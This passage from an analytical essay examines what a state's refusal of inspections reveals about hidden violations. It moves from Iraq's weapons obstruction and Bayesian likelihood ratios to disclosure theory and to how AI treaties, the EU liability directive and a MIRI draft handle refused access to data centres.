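Gregory Koblentz, an American political scientist, traces the obstruction of the late 1990s to Saddam's fear for his own safety, an argument Samuel Helfont explains in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (War on the Rocks, 2023). In 1991 Saddam gave the job of hiding weapons to the Special Security Organization, the agency that guarded him against coups and monitored his other intelligence services. When the inspectors learned of this, they wanted to investigate the agency. By then, however, the United States had backed a coup attempt and American intelligence had penetrated the inspection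 teams. Saddam therefore had good reason to keep the inspectors out whether or not the agency was hiding weapons, even though they had good reason to look inside. The same conflict lay behind many of the standoffs over ministries, "sensitive sites" and palaces. His fear had some basis, since the targets of the American and British bombing in December 1998 included his security services.

The best-known explanation is that Saddam was bluffing Iran. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he thought it too dangerous to let Iran see that he had disarmed, and that he found the inspectors' inconclusive reports useful. Saddam told an FBI interrogator much the same after his capture, and the National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents, accepts this account. *Misreading Intentions*, however, found no evidence of a concerted effort to keep Iraq's neighbours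 believing it had weapons, only of a general wish to look strong. The Senate committee's report sets out both views, but its conclusions give only the Survey Group's.

Historians who have worked in the captured archives agree with the CIA. Helfont points out that Iraq had denied having such weapons for a decade, which makes a bluff unlikely. Scholars have found no evidence in the files of a strategy of "deterrence by doubt," and the Iraqi general who coined the phrase later withdrew it. At a closed meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told his own leadership, "We have nothing; not even one screw." Fear of Iran may well have made him less eager to clear up the doubts, but that does not mean he planned to create them, and as a prisoner explaining a ruinous mistake, he had reason to call it a strategy.

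Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, puts more weight on Iraq's earlier lies. Sanctions stayed whether Iraq denied everything or admitted more, and admitting more also confirmed that it had been cheating. Saddam asked his advisers whether they wanted sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. American policy made the choice easier. From the mid-1990s Washington wanted Saddam gone whatever happened to his weapons, so Iraq had little to gain by meeting its burden of proof. *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, a study of American intelligence on Iraq's nuclear programme, cites Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, as saying that the Clinton administration did not want Iraq to be found in compliance.

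Braut-Hegghammer also argues that Saddam could not reliably control his own officials. According to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's notice for one of her talks, officials acted as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full co-operation in August 1995. The scientists who kept quiet about the anthrax were protecting themselves from Saddam rather than hiding a weapon from the inspectors.

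Clumsy attempts to comply could also look like concealment. In February 2003 the American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, played the Security Council an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up. Powell took this as evidence that Iraq was hiding existing weapons. Captured records later showed that Iraqi units were trying to clear away traces of the old programmes before inspectors found them, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*.

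The CIA believed that pride was also one of Iraq's reasons for concealment. The National Security Archive's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012) quotes a passage from *Misreading Intentions* on what a paranoid dictatorship would want to protect, including its reputation, status and technological abilities. Analysts had detected Iraq's deceptions but misread the reasons for them.

These explanations are mostly compatible. Koblentz's best explains the confrontations of the late 1990s, and Braut-Hegghammer's the contradictory behaviour of lower-ranking officials. Accounts still differ on how many Iraqis knew the truth. The Iraq Survey Group thought that only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of the decisions to disarm, whereas Helfont finds that Saddam repeatedly told his subordinates that the weapons were gone.

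### Open doors and empty sites

Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002, after Security Council resolution 1441 gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply, and this time Iraq let them in. Blix told the Council in January that they had gained access to every site they wanted to inspect, promptly in all cases but one (UN News, *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'*, 2003). By mid-February they had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites and found only a small number of empty chemical munitions, according to UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far* (2003). Radar searches for underground factories found none.

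Iraq also began, very late, to offer physical evidence in place of its missing records. It had said it destroyed 157 biological bombs at a firing range in 1991, and UNSCOM had confirmed 24 of them. In February 2003 Iraqi crews started digging there again and unearthed the remains of 104 more. Twenty-nine were still unaccounted for when the inspectors withdrew in March, and UNMOVIC judged that any germs inside them would have been dead by then.

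None of this changed many minds in Washington. The presidential commission on the intelligence failure, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, found that some analysts treated contrary information as a sign that Iraq was still concealing its weapons (Robb–Silberman commission, *Case Study*, 2005). A secret report that reached senior American officials in September 2002 had predicted that returning inspectors would cause little disruption because Iraq was good at deception. Anyone who believed this could decide in advance to discount inspections that found nothing. In January 2003 Powell asked where the evidence was that Iraq had destroyed its anthrax.

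Analysts had a precedent for discounting inspections that found nothing. In September 1991 inspectors had visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant, and their tests had found nothing. But if finding a weapon would have counted as proof that Iraq had them, failing to find one had to be some evidence that it did not. One empty building meant little in a country the size of Iraq, but finding nothing at three hundred sites should have meant more, particularly when intelligence agencies had suggested some of them. The British government's Butler review of 2004 expressed surprise that officials had not re-examined their intelligence in early 2003 as the inspectors kept finding nothing.

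In June 2003 Blix told the Security Council that banned items might still exist in Iraq, but that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that they did just because records were missing (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003).

### Iraq's legal breach

Defenders of the invasion reply that Iraq had to prove its disarmament and never did. The US government argued, in a text reproduced in *United Nations Bound* on the website for Pentagon official Douglas Feith's memoir *War and Decision*, that Iraq accepted these duties to end the Gulf War and then spent 11 years evading them.

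Iraq had made its disarmament harder to prove by destroying weapons in secret when resolution 687 required supervision. Its declaration of December 2002 was supposed to settle the open questions, but the biological part was essentially a rearranged version of one from 1997, according to UNMOVIC (2003). USINFO (2003), an American government news service, reported that Blix accepted Iraq might struggle to find evidence about its anthrax and VX, but said "it is not the task of the inspectors to find it". In resolution 1441, the Security Council unanimously declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations. The Council could do this without deciding whether Iraq had any weapons, just as the IAEA's Board could find North Korea in non-compliance without deciding how much plutonium it had.

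The argument fails when it treats Iraq's breach as evidence that Iraq still had the weapons. Because Iraq had the burden of proof, it remained under sanctions and inspection while the facts were uncertain, but that rule did not make it any more likely that the anthrax existed. Yet the Robb–Silberman commission found that intelligence analysts had also "shifted the burden of proof", requiring evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. That rule was defensible for the Security Council when it decided whether to lift an embargo, but the analysts' job was to estimate what was in Iraq. If governments had said only that Iraq had failed to account for its old weapons, they would have been right but would have had a much weaker case for war.

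Historians disagree about how far the mistaken inference caused the war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into those who think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve American dominance. The Robb–Silberman commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?* objects that the commission never examined how politicians used the intelligence, and argues that politics had distorted American thinking about Iraq since the early 1990s. Better reasoning by analysts might not have stopped the invasion, but the reasons their estimates were wrong are fairly easy to identify.

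### Where the reasoning went wrong

The commission accepted that Iraq's history made it reasonable to suspect the country had kept some weapons, but it blamed analysts for letting that hypothesis become a presumption.

Estimates of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons treated material missing from old accounts as existing stockpiles. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, all the estimates started from what was unaccounted for when inspections ended in 1998. In December 2000 American agencies put the chemical stockpile at 100 tons or less. By October 2002 they had raised their estimate to as much as 500 tonnes, although no inspector had entered the country in between. A separate Carnegie analysis (2004) suggests that the agencies also failed to allow for the decay of old weapons and assumed that production would keep growing regardless of inspections.

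Suspicion about Iraq's biological weapons also spread to its nuclear programme. Iraq had accounted for its nuclear work much better than its biological work, and the IAEA reported in 1999 that it had found no indication that Iraq had nuclear weapons or any practical ability to make the material for them. Most American agencies nevertheless concluded in 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, chiefly because it was buying high-strength aluminium tubes that could be used in uranium centrifuges. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. They had the same dimensions and material as the tubes in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts dismissed the explanation as a cover story. On that reasoning, nothing Iraq said about the tubes could have counted in its favour. The mistake was avoidable with the evidence available at the time, since specialists at the Department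 of Energy and the State Department doubted that the tubes suited centrifuges.

The analysts' picture of Iraq was also out of date. *Misreading Intentions*, as quoted in Time (2012), says that once a party has proved to be an effective deceiver, that knowledge strongly influences those observing it. By the CIA's own account, its analysts spent too little time on the possibility that Iraq had changed its behaviour and that its statements by the end of 1995 were mostly accurate.

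Finally, the presumption made bad evidence seem credible. Nearly everything the United States thought it knew about Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission found that CIA analysts relied on him too heavily because his stories matched what they already believed. His reports then seemed to confirm those beliefs.

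## How much a refusal should change an estimate

Analysts who took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons had considered how likely a state with such weapons is to obstruct inspectors, but they also needed to consider how likely a state without them is to do so. Bayes' rule uses both probabilities to determine how much the obstruction should change the estimated probability that the state has hidden weapons.

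### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20 per cent chance is 20 to 80, or odds of 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds of a violation after the refusal = odds before the refusal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a violator refuses, divided by the probability that a compliant state refuses. If the ratio is 1, both kinds of state are equally likely to refuse, so a refusal is not evidence either way. A refusal counts against the state if the ratio is above 1 and in its favour if the ratio is below 1. To convert odds back to a probability, the odds are divided by one plus the odds.

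Scholars have applied this kind of arithmetic to courtroom evidence for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* credits Finkelstein and Fairley with one of the first systematic analyses, in 1970. Judges rarely have real figures to put into the formula. The figures below are invented, but working through them exposes mistakes that are easy to miss when the argument is made only in words.

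Suppose inspectors think there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has broken a treaty. A violator would refuse them entry 90 per cent of the time. Compliant states have military secrets that an inspection would expose, so they would refuse 60 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, so a refusal raises the odds of a violation from 0.25 to 0.375, a probability of about 27 per cent. If compliant states refused only 10 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 9 and the same refusal would raise the estimate to about 69 per cent.

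It may help to imagine 100 such states, 20 of them violators.

| | Compliant states refuse 60% of the time | Compliant states refuse 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Violators that refuse | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Compliant states that refuse | 48 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 9 |
| Chance that a refusing state is a violator | 27% | 69% |
| Chance that a state admitting inspectors is a violator | 6% | 3% |

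If compliant states refuse 60 per cent of the time, a body that presumed every refusing state guilty would be wrong about 48 of the 66 refusing states, or 73 per cent. A compliant state could in principle rebut the presumption, but it might have to reveal the secrets it was protecting. At the same refusal rate, consent is stronger evidence than refusal, even before inspectors look at anything. Consent multiplies the odds of compliance by four, while refusal multiplies the odds of a violation by only one and a half.

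The result also depends on the other evidence. A ratio of 1.5 raises an estimate of 20 per cent to 27, but it raises 50 per cent to 60, which was enough for Lowland to win its river case. To get past 50 per cent, a claimant needs other evidence that makes a violation more than 40 per cent likely if the ratio is 1.5, or more than 10 per cent likely if it is 9. If a court wanted 95 per cent certainty before finding a state guilty of something very grave, the claimant would need to reach about 93 per cent without the refusal at a ratio of 1.5, and 68 per cent at a ratio of 9. Arbitrators therefore have good reason to insist that no party can win on an inference alone.

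Repeated refusals made for the same reason should not be counted as independent evidence. A state that closes a base today to protect a radar will close it next month for the same reason, so the later refusals add very little. Treating ten refusals as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise an estimate of 20 per cent to about 94 per cent. Iraq's years of standoffs looked like a large body of evidence partly because people counted the same few motives many times.

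### Protecting secrets makes a refusal more telling

Nobody has measured how often compliant states refuse inspections. But the body asking for access can influence how often they refuse, because that depends on what they would lose by allowing an inspection.

Suppose inspectors return to the 66 refusing states and offer managed access. Each state may cover its equipment, and the inspectors will take one sample that can reveal only the banned substance. Forty of the 48 compliant states accept, but all 18 violators still refuse because the sample would expose them. Violators now make up 69 per cent of the 26 states still refusing. The offer has cleared 40 states and strengthened the case against the rest. This is why Turkey's refusal of a simple document comparison was strong evidence and Saddam Hussein's refusal to open his own security agency was not.

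If the covers used to protect a state's secrets are large enough to hide the banned weapon, violators will accept the inspection too. Suppose 20 of 100 states are violators, and only 20 per cent of violators and 10 per cent of compliant states refuse. Then 33 per cent of the refusing states are violators, and the other 16 violators have let the inspectors in and may pass.

Refusal rates also depend on the penalty for refusing. A treaty that presumed guilt would lead some compliant states to grant access to avoid condemnation. If their refusal rate fell from 60 per cent to 30, the presumption would be wrong about 57 per cent of refusing states instead of 73, so a heavy penalty makes refusal more informative. But 24 compliant states would have given up real secrets, and the 24 still refusing would probably be those with the most to lose from disclosure.

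### Why silence can reveal the worst

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist selling apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If the label is blank, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the seller writes "at least six", the buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Since buyers always assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best by stating the true number.

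Economists call this result unraveling. Suppose, in arms control, that every state could prove how many banned missiles it had without expense or risk. States with none would do so at once. Everyone would then know that the silent states had at least one, so a state with exactly one would gain by proving that it had no more. States with two would follow, and so on, until only the state with the most missiles had nothing to gain by disclosing its number. If a court drew the worst inference from every refusal, states would seldom refuse.

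Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but cannot falsify it. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full truth would. A rational buyer may misjudge one product but is right on average, so if no product is underrated, none can be overrated either. The salesman therefore gains nothing by withholding data, and the buyer's best attitude is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

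Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then shows the best few, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A state with fifty buildings is in a similar position when inspectors have time to visit only five. If the inspectors choose the buildings at random, as the chemical weapons treaty allows, the state can't show them only the five cleanest.

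### Where the argument fails for states

Unraveling happens only if the seller can disclose information with little expense or effort and the buyer can verify it. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which might take years of medical training to explain. The buyer must also be able to tell that the seller is holding something back, and disclosure must affect nothing except the sale.

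Some government secrets come close to meeting these conditions. The interest rate on Canada's airline loan was a single number in a file, and Canada could have disclosed it under a confidentiality procedure. An absence of weapons is much harder to verify. Once Iraq had destroyed both its anthrax and its records, outsiders could not tell whether it was withholding evidence or had none left.

The condition that fails most often is that disclosure harms nothing else. A seller who opens a box of apples loses only the chance to overcharge, but disclosing Britain's naval orders would have revealed some genuine secrets. Britain's lawyers also could only guess how the judges would read the orders, whereas the apple seller knows that buyers prefer more apples.

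Unraveling often does not occur even among ordinary sellers, according to *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), which reviews evidence from markets including health care, education and finance. In a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Judges rarely get that feedback, since withheld files may stay closed for decades.

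### When a state gains from doubt

A state may also refuse inspectors because it has no weapons and does not want its enemies to know. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström 2008) models a big power facing a small one that may have tried to build advanced weapons. The attempt is expensive and may fail. Inspectors in the model never make mistakes and cost almost nothing, so expensive or unreliable proof cannot explain why unraveling fails.

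The big power's leader gains an amount *a* from attacking, which is negative for a peaceful leader. If the small power turns out to be armed, the attacker also suffers a loss *c*. Leaving an armed small power alone brings an expected loss *d*, because its weapons might reach terrorists. Attacking an unarmed state is therefore worthwhile if *a* is above zero, but attacking an armed one is worthwhile only if *a* is above *c* − *d*. A leader whose *a* lies between zero and *c* − *d* is an opportunist, who would attack a small power only if it were unarmed.

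An unarmed small power has an obvious reason to keep the opportunist guessing. An armed one may also stay silent, even though showing its weapons could deter an attack. The big power does not know whether the small power's leader is normal or "crazy", meaning more likely to share weapons with terrorists, and inspectors cannot find that out. If showing the weapons makes the leader look crazy, *d* rises and the big power attacks. Because armed states may stay silent for this reason, an unarmed state can do the same without revealing that it is unarmed.

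The model has more than one equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. In one, the small power always refuses inspections, armed or not, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and a refusal is no evidence of whether it has weapons. In another, it admits inspectors if it is armed and refuses if it is not. A refusal then proves that it is unarmed, and an analyst who took it as a sign of weapons would be wrong.

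Baliga and Sjöström also find that doubt about whether a small power is armed can benefit both sides. In the situations they concentrate on, a small power that cannot hide its weakness always tries to arm. One that can hide it has less reason to arm, and if weapons are expensive enough to build, even the opportunist prefers not to know whether it has them. But some opportunists attack an armed state that they would have left alone had they known.

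Their leading example, Saddam's supposed bluff, now looks doubtful. The model also assumes no penalty for refusing inspectors, but doubt about Iraq's weapons helped prolong the embargo against it. Israel, which has neither joined the NPT nor confirmed having nuclear weapons, fits the model better, though its ambiguity is more likely to hide weapons than a lack of them. The model is most useful for showing that the likelihood ratio can be 1 or less even when inspections are perfect, and that the ratio depends on how the other side would act on the results.

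### Openness as a military risk

Between the world wars, Britain opposed the inspections needed to police limits on armies and air forces. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites an Admiralty memorandum of 1932, which warned that stocks of some war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level". The shortage was tolerable only while other countries did not know about it. Ministers feared that if France saw how weak Britain was, it would stop trusting Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. A rival who inferred from British reluctance that Britain was hiding an arsenal would have been wrong.

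Coe and Vaynman build a general theory on such cases. Inspectors must see enough to make cheating too risky, which sets a minimum level of openness. But what they see may help the other side to attack or win an arms race, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, the two states cannot reach a deal that depends on inspections, even though both would be better off with one. This happens because the monitoring state cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns. Without that danger, a deal is always possible in their model, however tempting it is to cheat.

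How much an inspection would reveal beyond its purpose depends on what else is at the site. Verifying a ban on producing plutonium or enriched uranium requires visits to a few large plants, but verifying a ban on turning the material into bombs might require searches of many military bases, where inspectors would see much that is unrelated to the ban. The same request can therefore be more dangerous for one state than for another, and a refusal is weaker evidence of a violation when it comes from the state in more danger.

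Coe and Vaynman overstate the case when they argue that, without this conflict, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Iraq's earlier lies and its officials' fear also hindered inspections, and Washington wanted Saddam gone whatever inspectors found. Coe and Vaynman are right that sufficiently thorough inspections could have settled the facts, but their example is the Iraq Survey Group, which worked in Iraq after American troops had occupied it.

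Their account of the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles is more persuasive. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile facilities at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept such inspections at its own sites. The negotiators eventually settled for less, including a sensor at one missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. A government could have had many honest reasons to refuse inspections at any time and place, but far fewer to refuse the sensor.

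Their model also gives a reason for caution about presuming guilt. They assume that monitoring sometimes misses a cheat but never accuses a compliant state. They note that deals become harder to sustain as false accusations become more likely, because a state may then be punished even if it complies. A presumption based on refusal produces such accusations. If compliant states refuse 60 per cent of the time and violators 90 per cent, cheating raises a state's risk of condemnation only from 60 to 90 per cent. If better protection cuts the refusals of compliant states to 10 per cent, cheating raises the risk from 10 to 90 per cent, which gives states much more reason to comply.

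### The earlier cases compared

In seven of the earlier cases, something later came to light that helps in judging the refusal.

| Case | Stated reason | Conclusion drawn | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's naval orders, 1949 | Naval secrecy | None from the refusal; voyage lawful | Orders to test Albania's reaction, with a plan for retaliation |
| North Korea's two sites, 1993 | Military, not nuclear | The refusal was itself non-compliance | A bomb test in 2006, but the plutonium hidden by 1992 is still unknown |
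| Croatia's files in the Blaškić case, 1997 | Sovereignty and national security | No inference; the tribunal could report a refusal | Papers that helped the accused |
| Canada's airline loan, 1999 | Weak safeguards for business secrets; no prima facie case | None; claim not proven | Damaging but inconclusive terms; three other loans were unlawful |
| Iraq's weapons, to 2003 | Nothing left to declare | Governments inferred hidden stockpiles | No usable stockpile |
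| Serbia's minutes, 2007 | Military secrets | None evident | Deliberate support for the Bosnian Serb army; no known order for Srebrenica |
| Syria's bombed building, 2011 | Military, not nuclear | An undeclared reactor, mainly on physical evidence | Reactor parts and fuel |

Britain, Canada and Serbia all withheld material that would have hurt them, yet none of it, as far as anyone knows, proved the particular breach that their opponents alleged. That fits the idea that a refusal is better evidence of embarrassing contents than of guilt. But seven cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and they are not a representative sample. The evidence came out because archives opened, governments fell, another court unsealed its records or an army invaded. Myanmar's military files and Russia's files on the Litvinenko killing are still closed, so neither case is in the table. Governments with the most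 to hide may be best at keeping their files closed, in which case the table understates how often a refusal hides a breach. But historians and prosecutors search hardest where they expect a scandal, which would bias the table the other way.

Even a complete list of refusals would not be enough to calculate the likelihood ratio. It would show what share of refusing states were violators, but not how often compliant states refuse. Measuring that would also require a count of the compliant states that received a similar request and let the inspectors in.

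## What AI laws and draft AI treaties say about refused access

As of December 2026, no international AI agreement in force appears to give inspectors a right to enter a data centre or laboratory, so no state has yet refused them entry under one. The closest thing to a general AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, has many signatures but has not taken effect, and it excludes national security. Two other developments are more relevant to refused access: the European Union has enacted a presumption against companies that withhold evidence about their products, including software, and researchers have drafted treaties that would send inspectors into data centres. These drafts describe in detail how an inspection would start but give much less detail about what would happen if a state refused entry.

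### The Council of Europe's exclusion

The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. By June 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States and Britain but not China, according to the Council of Europe (2026). BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that it needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed only one, by the European Union, which is not a member.

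The Council of Europe's AI convention requires governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the convention is not meant to regulate AI technologies as such. Governments report on their own compliance to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors.

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024) excludes most of what a rival state would want to inspect. Under paragraph 2, a party need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Paragraph 3 excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Paragraph 4 excludes national defence altogether. A secret military training run could fall under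 all three. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls paragraph 2 a "blanket exemption" and notes that it applies to any type of organisation, so a private laboratory working for an intelligence agency would also be exempt.

This exclusion differs from a security exception like the one in trade law, which excuses a state from a duty it would otherwise have. Where the convention does not apply, a state has no duty under it to disclose anything, so its silence cannot be a breach. The text leaves some room for argument because it lacks the trade exception's words "it considers". A party could dispute whether another party's project really concerned national security, but it could not send inspectors to check.

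The exclusion also assumes that security work complies with other international law. If a member state's security service used a secret AI system to decide whom to detain, a detainee could still complain to the European Court of Human Rights, and the state would have to give the court the facts it needed.

The EU's AI Act has a narrower exclusion, which according to EU Monitor covers AI systems marketed or used exclusively for national security. A company that sold one model to both hospitals and an army would therefore still have to comply with the Act for the version it sold to hospitals.

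### A presumption against companies

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes companies liable for defective products that injure people, damage their property or destroy their personal data. It counts software as a product, including commercial AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside a business. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

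Suppose AI software in a patient's insulin pump sets her doses, and she collapses after an overdose. She must prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. She has her hospital records, but the manufacturer has the pump's logs and software test results.

Under Article 9, the patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then require the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the manufacturer fails to do so, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the pump was defective. The court must also presume that the defect caused the harm if such a defect typically causes that kind of harm. The patient still has to prove that she was harmed. The manufacturer may rebut either presumption, perhaps with independent tests of the same model.

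The judge only has to decide whether the manufacturer failed to disclose the logs. To draw an adverse inference, the judge would also have to decide what the logs would have shown.

A second presumption can apply even if the manufacturer discloses everything. If technical complexity makes a defect or its causal link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. For AI, this rule may matter more than the one on disclosure, because a company could disclose a model's entire code and training data and experts might still be unable to explain why the model recommended a particular dose.

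When a court decides how much disclosure is proportionate, the directive requires it to consider everyone's legitimate interests, including the confidentiality of trade secrets. If the court orders a company to disclose a trade secret, it can take measures to keep the information confidential during and after the case. Trade secrecy can therefore limit what a company must disclose and to whom, but it does not prevent the presumption once the court has ordered disclosure. The articles on disclosure do not mention national security.

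The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims (Council of the EU, 2024). If a company disobeyed an order to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

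The product liability rule works because a neutral judge decides what the company must disclose, can protect its secrets, and can enforce the judgment against its assets. If the presumption is wrong, the company pays compensation it did not owe. European governments' willingness to impose this rule on private companies is weak evidence that they would accept it for their own armies.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

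The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risk of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, and supervise those that use more than 10^22. Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

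Any party could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site based on "credible information about dangerous AI activities". The inspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. During that time, officials from another party could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The inspected state and the requesting state would both have to approve the inspectors, and no state would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

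But the inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. The draft does not require a council member to stand aside when the suspected site is its own, so either government could block an inspection of itself without formally refusing one. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but reversed the Convention's default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it.

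A related treaty text, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, changes this rule. Its *Article X* lets a majority of the council approve an inspection, and the inspectors work for a new international agency. This removes the veto only if the council has more than two members, since a majority of two is both of them.

Both texts require inspectors to protect secrets and to give the council only information relevant to the agreement. The MIRI draft adds that sensitive facilities, such as military data centres, could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. Inspectors reviewing training data would work under supervision, with a log of what they looked at, and could not take storage devices away.

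Another clause weakens this protection. The coalition's technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. The US government would therefore receive whatever a Chinese laboratory disclosed to the technical body, and vice versa. Inspectors could still leave irrelevant secrets out of their reports, but the technical body could not keep a secret from the two governments most likely to exploit it, so a state would have an honest reason to disclose as little as possible.

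### Who must prove what under the draft

Scher and colleagues specify a consequence for most situations in which the technical body cannot get the information it needs, but not for a refused challenge inspection.

| Situation | Consequence under the draft |
|---|---|
| The technical body cannot see enough of the data for a supervised training run | It may refuse to allow the run |
| It cannot verify what declared chips are doing | The chips must be switched off, and inspectors check that they stay off |
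| It cannot monitor a chip factory | The factory must stop making AI chips |
| Nobody has certified the destruction of broken or surplus chips | The chips count as working |
| Someone develops AI without authorisation and beyond the limits | The coalition assumes that the aim is superintelligence |
| A state refuses a challenge inspection | None stated |

The first four rules mostly concern activities and equipment that a state has declared or the coalition already knows about. They put the burden of proof on the state or company concerned without accusing it of anything. A data centre must shut down if inspectors cannot tell what it is doing, whether because of a military secret or a lack of suitable monitoring equipment. This resembles the embargo on Iraq, under which uncertainty counted against Iraq until it was resolved. The rule on broken chips would also prevent a repeat of Iraq's secret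 destruction of its weapons.

The system would give rivals a great deal of power over each other. Every supervised run needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and the draft does not require inspectors to give reasons for withholding it. An American inspector could hold up a harmless Chinese medical model, or the reverse, although an exception for medical technology might cover some of these cases.

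The draft's rule about superintelligence is a presumption about purpose that applies only after someone has shown that the development broke the limits. The draft has no procedure for rebutting the presumption. The IAEA's Board was more cautious about Syria, where it found an undeclared reactor but did not decide what the reactor was for.

The accuser bears the burden when a state has not declared a suspected site, and needs credible information to get an inspection. A state that refused the inspection would presumably be in breach, since the draft obliges it to grant access. The Executive Council could then demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend the use of force. But these decisions also need consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues do not specify whether anyone may conclude from the refusal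 that the site contains a banned project.

That omission matters most in Article XII, which lets a single party take "Protective Actions" against a state when it has "credible evidence" that the state is developing superintelligence, or is about to. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and launching military strikes. They are a last resort, normally after sanctions. The council reviews each one, but may do so only after the attack. The draft does not define credible evidence, so it is unclear whether a refusal of access would be enough. If it is, a state could be bombed for closing a base to protect an unrelated weapon, but giving refusals no weight would mean that a violator loses little by refusing.

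Scher and colleagues cite the December 1998 bombing of Iraq, which followed Iraq's failure to co-operate with inspectors, as a precedent for such actions. Iraq had little left to hide by then, so the bombing is an awkward precedent for treating a refusal as credible evidence.

Both texts would allow interviews with scientists who have worked on restricted research, and would allow auditors inside high-risk organisations. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would conduct the interviews, possibly with an official from the scientist's own country watching. *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It gives the job to the international agency, which could also monitor the scientists' whereabouts. States must assist with these checks, but again neither text specifies what follows if a government will not let a scientist talk, or if the scientist declines. A witness's silence may have little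 to do with the state's guilt, as with the Iraqi scientists who hid the truth about the anthrax out of fear.

### Proving that something is not happening

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., July 2025), a report from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists an "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the main difficulties of checking compliance with an AI agreement. Inspectors can prove a violation by finding one hidden data centre, but a state would have to account for every chip it might have to prove that there is none.

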